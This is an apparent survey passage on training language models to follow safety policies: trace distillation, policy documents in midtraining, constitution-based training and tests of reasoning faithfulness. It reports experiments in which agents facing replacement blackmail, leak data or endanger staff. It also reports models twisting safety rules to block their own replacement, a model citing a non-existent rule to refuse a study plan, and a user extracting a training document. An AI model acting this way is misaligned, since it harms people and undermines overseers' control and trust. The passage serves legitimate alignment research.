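The safety policies cover eight categories: hate and harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property. Each policy has an objective and a set of rules for responding, based on the published policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Removing duplicates reduced 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources to 40,961. GPT-4o assigned each remaining request to one or more categories, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a reasoning trace and an answer with the matching policy in its prompt.

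GPT-4o also served as the judge. It scored each example out of 10 on three counts:

- **Safety compliance.** Both the trace and the answer had to be helpful, honest and harmless.
- **Policy relevance.** The trace had to use the rules that applied and no others.
- **Reasoning accuracy.** The trace had to be coherent and had to lead to the answer given.

The team kept only the 2,368 examples, about 6%, that scored 10 on all three. It cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing examples from the sources and categories that were most common among those left, so that no one kind of request dominated. Training made five passes through the 1,000 examples, which is about 40 weight updates at the team's batch size. This took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards for an 8-billion-parameter model.

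The students were five models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had made by distilling R1's general reasoning into smaller models. They reasoned well but were easy to misuse. After training, their share of safe answers on four tests rose by an average of 40 points, while their score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge fell by an average of 1.1 points. The table compares three of the students with the Instruct model of the same family and size, which had conventional safety training.

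| | Safe answers (%): Instruct / R1-distilled / after STAR-1 | Reasoning: R1-distilled / after STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 81.6 / 35.8 / 90.3 | 44.2 / 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 80.7 / 45.4 / 93.3 | 60.4 / 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 85.0 / 55.7 / 94.6 | 56.3 / 55.2 |

The STAR-1 models score 9 to 13 points higher than the Instruct models, so much of the 40-point gain brings the reasoning models up to the level that conventional training already reached. The rest is impressive for so little data, and most of it comes from safer answers to adversarial prompts. On WildJailbreak, a set of such prompts, the 7B Instruct model gave safe answers 57% of the time and the 7B STAR-1 model 88%. The loss in reasoning ability varies by model and task, and the 7B model lost 3 points on average and more than 5 on programming.

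All 1,000 training requests were harmful, and none of these tests measures over-refusal. OPSA's trainers used a separate context for harmless requests to guard against over-refusal.

Wang and colleagues credit the result to the policy-based reasoning and the strict filter. They also found that models that do not habitually reason learned less well from the STAR-1 data and lost more of their other abilities, which is consistent with the difference between Anthropic's two Qwen models.

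### Students that know the rule and still break it

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used the larger set of 41,000 STAR requests to train six ordinary chat models on traces from seven reasoning models. Stronger teachers did not reliably produce safer students. More surprisingly, a single student could answer the same request inconsistently. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request instead of one, many of the requests that had first received an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. Even the unsafe answers usually came with the kind of reasoning the student had learned.

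The researchers suspected that the student's old behavior had persisted, so they compared the trained student with the same model before training. The KL divergence between the two, averaged over the tokens of an answer, tended to be lower for unsafe answers, meaning that the student's predictions were closer to the original model's.

This suggests generating eight answers and keeping the one whose internal representation least resembles the original model's. Doing so cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three tests. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by 8% and 11%, a loss the paper calls minimal. Choosing the answer the student was most certain of instead raised attack success by 46% to 87%. Reinforcement learning didn't remove the problem, since choosing the answer least like the original model's still cut attack success by 22% to 48% afterwards.

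Fine-tuning on traces teaches the student to work from the request to the relevant rule and then to an answer, but the student can still comply directly as it did before, and which it does can depend on chance. These models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and were trained with adapters that change relatively few weights. A full-scale run like OpenAI's may overwrite more of the old behavior.

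Two papers from 2026 question the material used to build the traces. One of them, *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, argues that long lists of code-like rules make a model rigid, so that it turns away people such as an instructor preparing cybersecurity lessons. Its method pairs a short set of rules with worked cases that serve as precedents, and uses reinforcement learning to train the model on safety reasoning the model generates itself. It reports less over-refusal and better resistance to attack. For Clause 12, a case might be a nurse who asks about a hospital dose above the leaflet's limit, which the clause as written handles badly.

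*Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that putting safety rules directly into the training data did not help in its experiments. Instead, the model learns to decide when a request is risky enough to look up the guidelines, which stay outside the weights. An editor could then change Clause 12 without retraining the model, and the model would process the extra text only for risky requests. But reinforcement learning made the model look up the guidelines too often, and the researchers had to adjust the training rewards to correct this.

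## Training on documents that explain the policy

Deliberative alignment teaches a policy through worked cases, each with a request, reasoning that applies the rules, and an answer. A model can also learn about the policy from ordinary prose before it trains on any cases. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a training stage for this, between pretraining and the training that produces an assistant. For Clause 12, the procedure would look roughly like this:

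1. The developer splits the policy text into separate claims. One is that the assistant gives the leaflet's range, and another is that it won't go higher because it can't check a user's weight.
2. A language model with the policy in its prompt writes a large and varied set of documents that discuss these claims. One might be a pharmacists' newsletter about an assistant that wouldn't approve four tablets, and another a forum argument over whether the rule is too strict.
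3. A pretrained model trains on the documents as it did on web text, by predicting each next token.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on conversations, including some in which the assistant follows the policy. Li and colleagues call this last part alignment fine-tuning.

### Statements about a policy and behavior under it

In both context distillation and step 3, a model with the policy in its prompt writes the training text, and the student never gets the policy itself. The difference is in what the student learns to predict. For a request $x$, an answer $y$ and a document $d$, the two losses are

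$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log p_\theta(d)$$

The first loss falls when the student becomes more likely to answer the tablet question as the teacher did, and the second falls when it becomes more likely to write the newsletter. The second loss does not directly reward refusing four tablets, and the counting experiment from 2021 gives a reason to doubt that training on the newsletter will lead to the refusal.

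There are also reasons to expect training on these documents to have some effect. The model produces an assistant's replies by continuing the text of a conversation, and the documents describe that assistant. Lampinen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning lagged less behind prompting when the new facts belonged to a large, consistent body of knowledge, as they would in a good set of documents.

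Still, a model can learn what the documents say without acting on it. When Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about traits it wanted the model to have, the early versions got better at listing the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The examples in step 4 are meant to connect the knowledge to the behavior.

### One set of cheese preferences, two sets of values

Li and colleagues' clearest demonstration uses conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. A model trained on these conversations could learn to favor whatever is cheap and easy to find, or whatever is associated with American culture, or it could learn only the preferences about cheese.

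The team wrote two specifications, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. It trained a separate copy of the pretrained model Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. On subjects missing from the conversations, the affordability model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that had the documents and general instruction training, but no cheese conversations, showed these values less strongly.

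Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of why this could happen. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that the assistant values affordability, $B$ that it values American things, and $D$ the cheese conversations:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The conversations fit both hypotheses equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and fine-tuning leaves the odds unchanged. If the documents had already moved the odds to 9 to 1 in favor of affordability, the odds would still be 9 to 1 after fine-tuning. Training a network isn't literally Bayesian inference, but the analogy predicts that documents will matter most where the examples are ambiguous.

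The result only partly held up when others repeated it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran the cheese experiment on six models and separated two effects. Documents praising American things might simply make a model more pro-American, with or without the cheese. The more interesting claim is that documents change what the model learns from the cheese conversations. To isolate that, they calculated

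$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

where $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value. Suppose a model scores 0.40 with neither kind of training, 0.45 with cheese alone, 0.55 with documents alone and 0.75 with both. The result is 0.15, the part of the gain that neither kind of training explains by itself.

Of the twelve such figures (six models, two values), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the largest effect for the American value (0.16) and none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo model showed the reverse (0.01 and 0.20). Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and ran each condition only once, so some of this inconsistency may be noise. The documents did change the models, but often directly rather than by guiding how the models interpreted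 the examples.

### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model runs a company's email, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking information or endangering an employee.

The specification for this test covered self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user, with no tools or email, so the test was very different from training.

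The table gives the share of runs with a harmful action, as Li and colleagues reported it and as Baines and colleagues remeasured it on the released models. The middle row is the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment on its own.

| Misaligned runs (%) | Qwen2.5-32B: reported / re-measured | Qwen3-32B: reported / re-measured |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68 / 67 | 54 / 51 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces and answers | 48 / 48 | 14 / 14 |
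| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5 / 3 | 7 / 11 |

The documents made a very large difference for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on traces, and the documents lowered the second measurement by only about 3 more points. In both models, documents followed by fine-tuning on plain answers, without traces, worked better than fine-tuning on traces alone. A developer who worries that training on reasoning would make it less candid might therefore use documents instead.

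Li and colleagues then varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same result, and Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many when the examples included reasoning traces. But with enough of those examples, Qwen3 reached almost zero misalignment with or without the documents. The documents may therefore matter less to a company that does a lot of reasoning training afterwards, although there could still be a difference that the test can't detect when both methods score near zero.

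Both Qwen models were already working assistants when this training began, so the experiment is better evidence about adding a policy to a finished model than about midtraining in the strict sense, where the documents are introduced partway through training.

### Rules, more rules, or reasons

Because the documents can include a policy's reasons, the method can be used to test how a policy should be written. Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the values and motivations behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many narrower ones, with the same total length as the second. All three used the same amount of training data.

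Both longer versions led to less misalignment than the bare rules. They differed more in how often the models misused the policy by reinterpreting its safety rules to justify a harmful act. For instance, an email agent trained on Clause 12 might decide that protecting patients from overdoses entitles it to block its own replacement. Qwen2.5 misused the policy in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with the reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

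This supports explaining why a rule exists. It gives weaker support for replacing rules with values, because all three specifications kept the rules and adding detail without reasons also helped. Google DeepMind came to a similar view after failures. Documents generated from a short list of traits forced the traits into situations where they didn't belong, and the team suspects that this teaches a model to show a trait all the time. The text that worked best also explained how to trade the traits off and when to set them aside, but the team didn't test this separately.

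### How Anthropic trains on its constitution

Anthropic gives the same argument for the form of its current constitution, which replaced a list of standalone principles in January 2026. The company now thinks a model needs to understand the reasons behind the behavior it is taught in order to act well in situations nobody foresaw, though it still prohibits a few of the highest-stakes actions outright, such as helping with a bioweapons attack. Anthropic says the document, *Claude's Constitution*, is the final authority on the model's intended character, and that it aims to make all its other training consistent with it. The constitution covers the general-access Claude models, but some specialized models don't fully fit it.

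Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training. Claude generates much of the data, which includes material that teaches what the constitution says, conversations where it might apply, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings are similar to those made by the AI judge in the original Constitutional AI, and the rest of the data includes both documents and something close to context distillation.

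*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this method in practice. Claude proposes about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and splits each into subtypes. It then drafts documents with the full constitution in its prompt, and a new instance reviews and rewrites each draft. Claude is instructed to use a range of tones, including in documents critical of the constitution, and not to invent claims about what the constitution contains. The final set held over 300 million tokens. Training on a large, well-constructed set that emphasized stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

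To check whether the document format mattered, the team also turned each set of documents into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining gets a model used to absorbing facts from documents, whereas training on conversations full of unfamiliar claims might teach it that the assistant makes things up.

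Their other main ingredient is much closer to context distillation. The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an agent declines to misbehave in situations very similar to those in the test, but misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. They then regenerated the transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, and removed those instructions before training. With the best instructions, misalignment fell to about 3%. The agent declined to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it explained more of its ethical reasoning in the visible answer.

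A set of conversations called "difficult advice", in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, did even better for its size. Claude writes a first answer with part of the constitution in its system prompt, and a new instance given the same section rewrites the answer to fit it more closely. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered misalignment to about 1%, which had otherwise taken 85 million tokens of test-like transcripts. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, so most of the benefit came from revising the answers with the policy text in context.

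Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The constitution's documents are therefore one part of a larger training process, and the published experiments don't show how much of a finished Claude model's behavior comes from those documents.

### Where other developers found less

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much weaker effects. The team started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which fictional AIs choose a good action, and another on the same number of documents in which the AIs choose a bad one. The third was trained on neither set. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

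The three versions ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but the gaps were small. On tests less similar to the documents, the differences mostly disappeared. In realistic conversations, including a test of compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, training on good and bad documents usually gave similar results, and both did at least as well as training on no documents. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. Average scores on agent tests did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, whether the characters in them behave well or badly.

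In a study of constitutional midtraining, researchers generated 394 million tokens of documents from Anthropic's constitution. They trained Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on these documents and an equal amount of ordinary text. They trained a control model on ordinary text only. They tested each model after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after training on unrelated mathematics problems.

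The documents lowered the blackmail rate by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points at the three stages. Fine-tuning made every model more prone to blackmail, but the gap remained. Models trained on the documents also still answered new safety questions better than the control did. Their advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on three other tests, which measured whether the model behaved differently when it thought no one was watching, whether it gave way when a user pushed back, and how it resolved conflicts between values. Baines and colleagues, reviewing the study, wrote that the effects were weaker when models had to resist active pressure or conflict.

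The researchers attribute this to documents setting a model's default behavior without equipping it to resist pressure. The blackmail result doesn't fit this explanation well, because that scenario puts the model under considerable pressure. The study also didn't test the same content as fine-tuning examples, so it can't show that midtraining is the best stage to introduce it.

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 3 Flash combined documents with examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote answers to difficult personal questions with the relevant traits in its system prompt, and the team removed that prompt before training. Four tests differed deliberately from this data:

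- a therapy role-play in which a simulated client tries to get the model to endorse delusions
- tasks where breaking a constraint would help the model meet a target
- the scenario of an agent facing replacement
- five-turn conversations in which another model tries to provoke a breach of a given trait

The conversation examples improved results on all four, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Documents helped on most of them and often added to the gain from the examples. But the team got no positive results from documents for many weeks, often because the training severely damaged the model's other abilities. Starting from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant seemed to help.

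### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the documents' content. Li and colleagues, Anthropic, and Google DeepMind trained on descriptions of the model's own intended character and the reasons for it. OpenAI trained on stories about other AIs and lists teaching a model about its own specification as future work.

The training that followed probably matters more. OpenAI gave its models no examples of good conduct, whereas Li and colleagues got their best results by adding such examples. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their tasks rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems.

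The studies also agree most closely on blackmail. Even in OpenAI's experiment, the model trained on good examples did best on the blackmail test. Much of the strongest evidence for training on documents therefore comes from one family of scenarios, in which an AI is about to be replaced. Improvement in those scenarios may not carry over to a user asking for four tablets.

Baines and colleagues tested some of these explanations in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, which never mentions cost, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The team then fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 8,192 assignments where both approaches gave the same answer. When the approaches later conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model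 trained on cost documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Replacing 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones that put cost above the charter reduced charter-following from 90% to 13%. Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect of midtraining is brittle. It may be less fragile than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both approaches, so every example that could distinguish between them favored cost. In the Bayesian picture, if a clerk who minimizes cost were only twice as likely as one who follows the charter to produce each of the 164 examples, together they would shift the odds by a factor of $2^{164}$, which no plausible set of documents could offset. The result is still a concern for developers, because real training data contains mistakes, and those mistakes may be the only examples that bear on a particular rule.

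The Qwen models were somewhat more resistant to contradictory examples. When 2% of Qwen2.5's examples contradicted the specification, misalignment rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. When 20% did, misalignment in the model with documents returned to its level before any of this training.

Documents also only partly taught models the rules that no example demonstrated. The charter had seven clauses that could decide an assignment, and the team left two of them out of the fine-tuning examples. Models learned the other five fully with or without documents. On the two missing clauses, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that worked through a case under those clauses. If no example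 showed the assistant putting the emergency number first, documents about Clause 12 might get it to do so about half the time.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect again. In a smaller Gemma model, charter documents increased charter-following by 34% when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous assignments. A version that reasoned before choosing often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in the documents, but still picked the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

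## Whether the model can recall and cite the policy

The small Gemma model quoted some of its charter's wording but then picked the cheapest crew instead of following it. A model can also follow a rule that it can't state. "Knowing" Clause 12 can therefore mean four different abilities, and a tester needs to check each one separately.

### Four abilities

| Ability | The check | A good result for Clause 12 |
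|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the wording | Ask the model to recite the clause | "Do not suggest a dose above that range, whatever reason the user gives" |
| Paraphrasing | Ask for its rule on doses | It keeps to the leaflet because it can't check a user's weight, age or other medicines |
| Choosing the clause | Pose the tablet question and read the reasoning trace | The trace turns to the rule on doses, not to one on self-harm or drug abuse |
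| Acting on it | Pose the tablet question and read the answer | The answer gives the two-tablet limit, cites the leaflet and declines to approve four |

A student model fine-tuned only on a prompted teacher's answers may respond perfectly to a question the policy covers. But it can't recite the relevant clause if a tester asks, because it was never trained on the policy's text. It also writes no reasoning trace, so the tester can't check whether it chose the right clause.

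If this student were asked to state its rule, it might infer the rule reasonably well from its own behavior, but it would have to guess the reason. A second version of the clause could forbid higher doses because the company's lawyers object to them. If the teacher's answers never mention a reason, both versions produce the same training data, so the student cannot learn which one the developer wrote, however much of that data it is trained on.

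Recitation is the most fragile of the four abilities. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.999 will reproduce a 1,000-token passage without error only 37% of the time. Most errors are harmless, but dropping "not" from "Do not suggest a dose above that range" reverses the rule. Paraphrase is a better test of whether the model has the content, because a paraphrase can be correct in many different wordings.

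Passing one check is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. For example, Google DeepMind found that early Gemini models were better at listing their traits than at showing them.

### What each kind of training text leaves behind

Training makes a passage more probable only if the student has to predict that passage or something close to it. How much of the policy the student can recall after context distillation should therefore depend on how much of it the teacher repeats.

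Answers repeat almost none of the policy's text. For example, the answer "The leaflet's limit is two tablets" applies Clause 12 without repeating any of its sentences. OpenAI trains on reasoning traces partly to avoid losing the policy's text in this way.

A trace still holds only the parts of the policy that bear on one request. Common rules turn up in thousands of traces and rare ones in a handful. Suppose the sentence about putting the emergency number first applies to 1 in 500 requests. In a training set of 1,000 examples, the size of STAR-1, the chance that no trace mentions it is

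$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.14$$

A student trained on that set could know the leaflet rule by heart and never have met the emergency rule.

Documents about the policy avoid this problem because their writer can cover every claim in it, including those that rarely matter in use. A student trained on them should be able to paraphrase the policy well, and to recall its wording if the documents quote it at length. The format seems to matter too, since Anthropic's models recalled the constitution better after training on documents than on conversations with the same content.

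A developer could also train the model on the policy text itself. This is the most direct way to teach the wording, but it may not teach the behavior.

### A document recovered from Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite long passages of a text that had shaped its training. He had noticed that the newly released model was producing fragments of what looked like an internal document called a "soul overview". According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, he went on to recover a long text with detailed instructions about the model's character, ethics and view of itself.

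Claude might also have made the text up or copied it from a hidden part of its prompt. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) quotes Weiss rejecting both explanations because the text was "too stable to be pure inference" and "too lossy to be runtime injection."

"Stable" means that repeated attempts kept giving the same text. An invented document should vary between attempts. If it had just 20 places where the model was equally likely to continue in either of two ways, two independent attempts would match throughout about once in a million tries. This argument depends on some randomness in the sampling, since software that always picks the most probable token returns the same text every time, invented or not. The news aggregator Particle.news' *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 ‘Soul’ Text Came From Internal Training Guide* notes that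 other users reported matching snippets on Reddit, which helps address this concern.

"Lossy" means that the text contains errors. A model copying from its prompt makes very few, so a text with long verbatim stretches and some errors looks more like recall from memory than copying.

Amanda Askell, lead author on the 2021 paper that introduced context distillation, confirmed on X that the text was based on a real document and wrote that "we did train Claude on it, including in SL", meaning supervised learning. Particle.news summarizes her as saying that the extracted versions were largely faithful but not always perfect. She could compare them with the original, so her judgment is better evidence of accuracy than agreement between attempts, because a model that has firmly learned a wrong word will repeat it in every attempt.

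Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new constitution* that it is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5. Comparing the extracted text with the published version wouldn't give a reliable error rate, because Anthropic was still revising the document in December. A difference could be an error in Claude's recall or a later edit.

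The case is good evidence that a model can store long passages of a policy in its weights. It is less informative about context distillation, because Askell's wording most naturally means the document itself was in the training data. Training on answers written with the document in context would have done little to teach Claude to reproduce whole passages of it. The extraction also doesn't show how much those passages govern Claude's behavior.

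Whether the model can recall the policy matters to anyone who trains a policy into a model to keep it confidential, because removing the text from the prompt hides it only if the training data didn't repeat much of it.

Whether the model can recall the text also depends on how a tester asks for it. Training on a document teaches a model to predict each token from the ones before it, so the model may continue a passage from its opening words but fail when someone asks what Clause 12 says. That failure is therefore poor evidence that the weights don't contain the clause.

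### Choosing the right clause

If a model writes traces, a tester can measure how often it cites a rule when the rule applies, and how often its citations of that rule are appropriate. Suppose Clause 12 applies to 50 of 200 test requests, and the model cites it in 45 traces, 36 of them on requests where it applies. The first rate is 36 out of 50, or 72%, and the second is 36 out of 45, or 80%. Both are necessary because a model that cited Clause 12 in every trace would score 100% on the first rate but only 25% on the second.

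In deliberative alignment, the student should learn to cite the policy mainly from fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, it would never train on text that mentions specific clauses. The judge's score could indicate that an answer was good, but not which clause made it good. The student would still cite clauses without reinforcement learning, but it would have had less practice applying them.

Filtering the teacher's traces should also affect how often the student cites the policy. If the teacher mentions the relevant clause in 85% of its traces, a student that imitates all of them will learn to mention it about that often. Discarding the other 15% should raise the student's rate, though the rate might still fall in long conversations if every training example was a single exchange.

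The best evidence that reasoning traces improve citation comes from a related task, judging whether a described case complies with a policy. *Scaling Policy Compliance Assessment with Policy Reasoning Traces* generated traces that connect cases to particular clauses, then supplied them either in the prompt or as training data. Both uses improved the models' judgments, with the best results yet reported on HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and GDPR, the European data protection law. The traces also helped models cite clauses accurately.

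This supports training on traces, with two reservations. First, both laws are public and widely discussed, so the model's pretraining data probably included them, while it could learn Clause 12 only from the developer. Second, a model that can identify which clause a hospital has broken may not use the right clause when writing its own answer.

Citing more rules doesn't necessarily lead to better answers. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* compared extensive safety codes with simpler ones illustrated by cases. Referring to the extensive codes made models safer only some of the time and consistently made them less helpful.

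*Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* attributes this to distilling explicit rules into traces, which creates a rigid link between remembering a rule and refusing. If most traces that mention Clause 12 end in a refusal, the student can learn to refuse whenever it recalls the clause. A user who only asks for the normal dose of ibuprofen would then get a correct quotation from Clause 12 but no dose, although the clause requires the model to give one.

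### From a cited clause to the cause of an answer

A trace that cites Clause 12 and then declines four tablets may not explain the answer, most simply because the clause may not exist. For instance, o1-preview refused to write a study plan on the basis of a rule that did not exist. Training on traces probably encourages such inventions, because the student learns that a rule usually appears at a certain point in its reasoning. When it has no suitable rule in memory, a plausible invented one may be the most probable text.

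OpenAI's monitor counted invented rules only when they led the model to withhold information, so it excluded any that led to a good answer. Anyone who has the policy can easily catch invented clauses by having a judge model look up each citation. This check won't reveal a strained reading of a real clause, such as the Qwen models' use of their own safety rules to justify harm.

A model can also cite a real, relevant policy and read it correctly, but only after reaching its decision. An o1 trace that OpenAI published with its work on deliberative alignment may be an example. The model decodes a request written in cipher and calls it "disallowed or borderline disallowed" before writing "Let's check the policy." OpenAI cut what comes next from the published trace, so readers can't see which text the model recalled.

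The order proves little by itself. A careful person might also form a first impression and then look up the rule, and "borderline" leaves room for the check to change the outcome. But the trace would probably read much the same if the check had made no difference.

Training makes the problem worse, because it teaches the model to cite the policy whether or not the citation is doing any work. Suppose half of a model's refusals really depend on the clause it names. If the model cites the clause in 95% of those refusals and in 80% of the others, then a reader who sees a citation should raise the probability that it mattered from 50% to only

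$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 0.54$$

The fine-tuning loss doesn't force the answer to depend on the trace either. When a request is blatantly harmful, the student can predict a refusal from the request alone. The trace matters more for the tablet question, where a refusal isn't obvious and the answer has to cite a leaflet.

The student models that Pathmanathan and Huang trained usually produced safety reasoning even when their answers were unsafe, so such reasoning doesn't guarantee safe behavior.

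A more direct test is to edit the trace. A researcher takes a trace $z$ in which the model writes that Clause 12 rules out four tablets, and changes that sentence to say that the clause allows four for heavier users. Call the edited trace $z'$. The model then continues from each version, and the researcher compares how often it declines:

$$\Delta = P(\text{declines} \mid x, z) - P(\text{declines} \mid x, z')$$

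If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.20, the answer depends heavily on the trace's discussion of the clause. If it falls only to 0.93, either the citation barely mattered or the model had other sufficient reasons for its answer. Even a large $\Delta$ shows only how the citation affects the answer, not why the model wrote it. The model might have been disposed to refuse as soon as it read the request, then picked a clause to justify refusing.

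This matters beyond policy training because people who oversee AI systems use traces to monitor models and investigate what went wrong. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, draws on 25 interviews with experts to examine how long such methods will keep working.

A trace can also leave out part of how the model reached its answer. The student model that Snell and colleagues trained to add long numbers usually got the sum right without writing out the steps. A reasoning model could similarly decide about four tablets before its trace mentions Clause 12, or apply the clause without mentioning it at all.

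A developer can partly avoid this problem by ignoring the trace and choosing requests where Clause 12 and general caution call for different answers. For example, if someone asks for the normal dose of ibuprofen, a cautious model that hasn't learned the clause might refer them to a doctor, while a model that has learned it should give the range and name the leaflet.

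## Which requests the training covers

In context distillation, the student never trains on Clause 12 itself. The clause affects the student only by changing the teacher's predictions on the requests the developer chose. The student must therefore learn from those requests to give the normal dose of ibuprofen and name the leaflet.

The loss that Ye and colleagues minimize, like the older losses, is an average over those requests, so it splits into two parts:

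$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{other}} + w\,L_{12}$$

Here $w$ is the share of training requests on which Clause 12 changes the teacher's predictions, $L_{12}$ is the average loss on those requests, and $L_{\text{other}}$ is the average loss on the rest. If no request is relevant to the clause, $w$ is zero and the clause does not affect the loss, so training would produce the same student even if the developer reversed the clause's meaning.

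Training on a request about the right subject can also change the student very little if its answer probabilities are already close to the teacher's. Under forward KL, the gradient on the student's score for an answer is the difference between the student's probability and the teacher's. The table uses invented probabilities and treats each whole answer as a single choice.

| Request | Teacher's usual answer | Teacher / student probability | Forward KL | Pressure |
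|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who won the 1966 World Cup?" | England | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| "Can I take forty tablets at once?" | Declines | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| "I weigh 120 kilos. Can I take four?" | Declines | 0.90 / 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Clause 12 does not apply to the football question. It does apply to the request about forty tablets, but the student already declines that request almost as often as the teacher does, so training on it changes the student one-sixtieth as much as training on the question about four tablets.

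Fu and colleagues note the same property in OPSA, where positions on which teacher and student already agree contribute little to the gradient. They treat it as an advantage because they could keep requests the model already handled safely and training would still concentrate on the others. But it also means that the size of a training set is a poor guide to how much the student learns about any one clause. A run of 50 batches of 128 uses 6,400 requests. If Clause 12 applies to 1 in 500 of them, it comes up about 13 times, and the student may already answer most of those correctly.

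A student could still follow a clause its training didn't cover, because training on one request changes weights that affect its answers to other requests. This effect seems unreliable. In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, models without documents about the charter usually made the wrong choice on the two clauses missing from their examples.

Many distillation experiments are designed so that the training covers the kinds of question in the test. Ye and colleagues, for example, took their training and test questions from the same medical and hate-speech datasets. Someone who has only a policy text has no such dataset.

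### Writing requests from the policy

*PolicyAlign*, which Chang Wu and colleagues at Alibaba and two universities published in June 2026, is a method for a developer that has written safety rules but no good examples yet of a model following them. Its motivating example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that spread so quickly that Chinese agencies issued urgent safety notices in March 2026, before anyone had collected such examples.

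The method has five steps:

1. The developer lightly rewrites the policy as instructions suitable for a system prompt.
2. A strong model, such as GPT-5.4, reads the policy and writes a large number of requests that would violate it. The prompt asks for a range of violations, levels of severity and ways of wording them.
3. The model that the developer wants to train answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without.
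4. Software scores each request by how much the policy changed the answer, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The team calls this policy-sensitive filtering.
5. The student trains on its own answers to those requests, using reverse KL against a teacher that has the policy in its prompt.

The score for a request $x$ is

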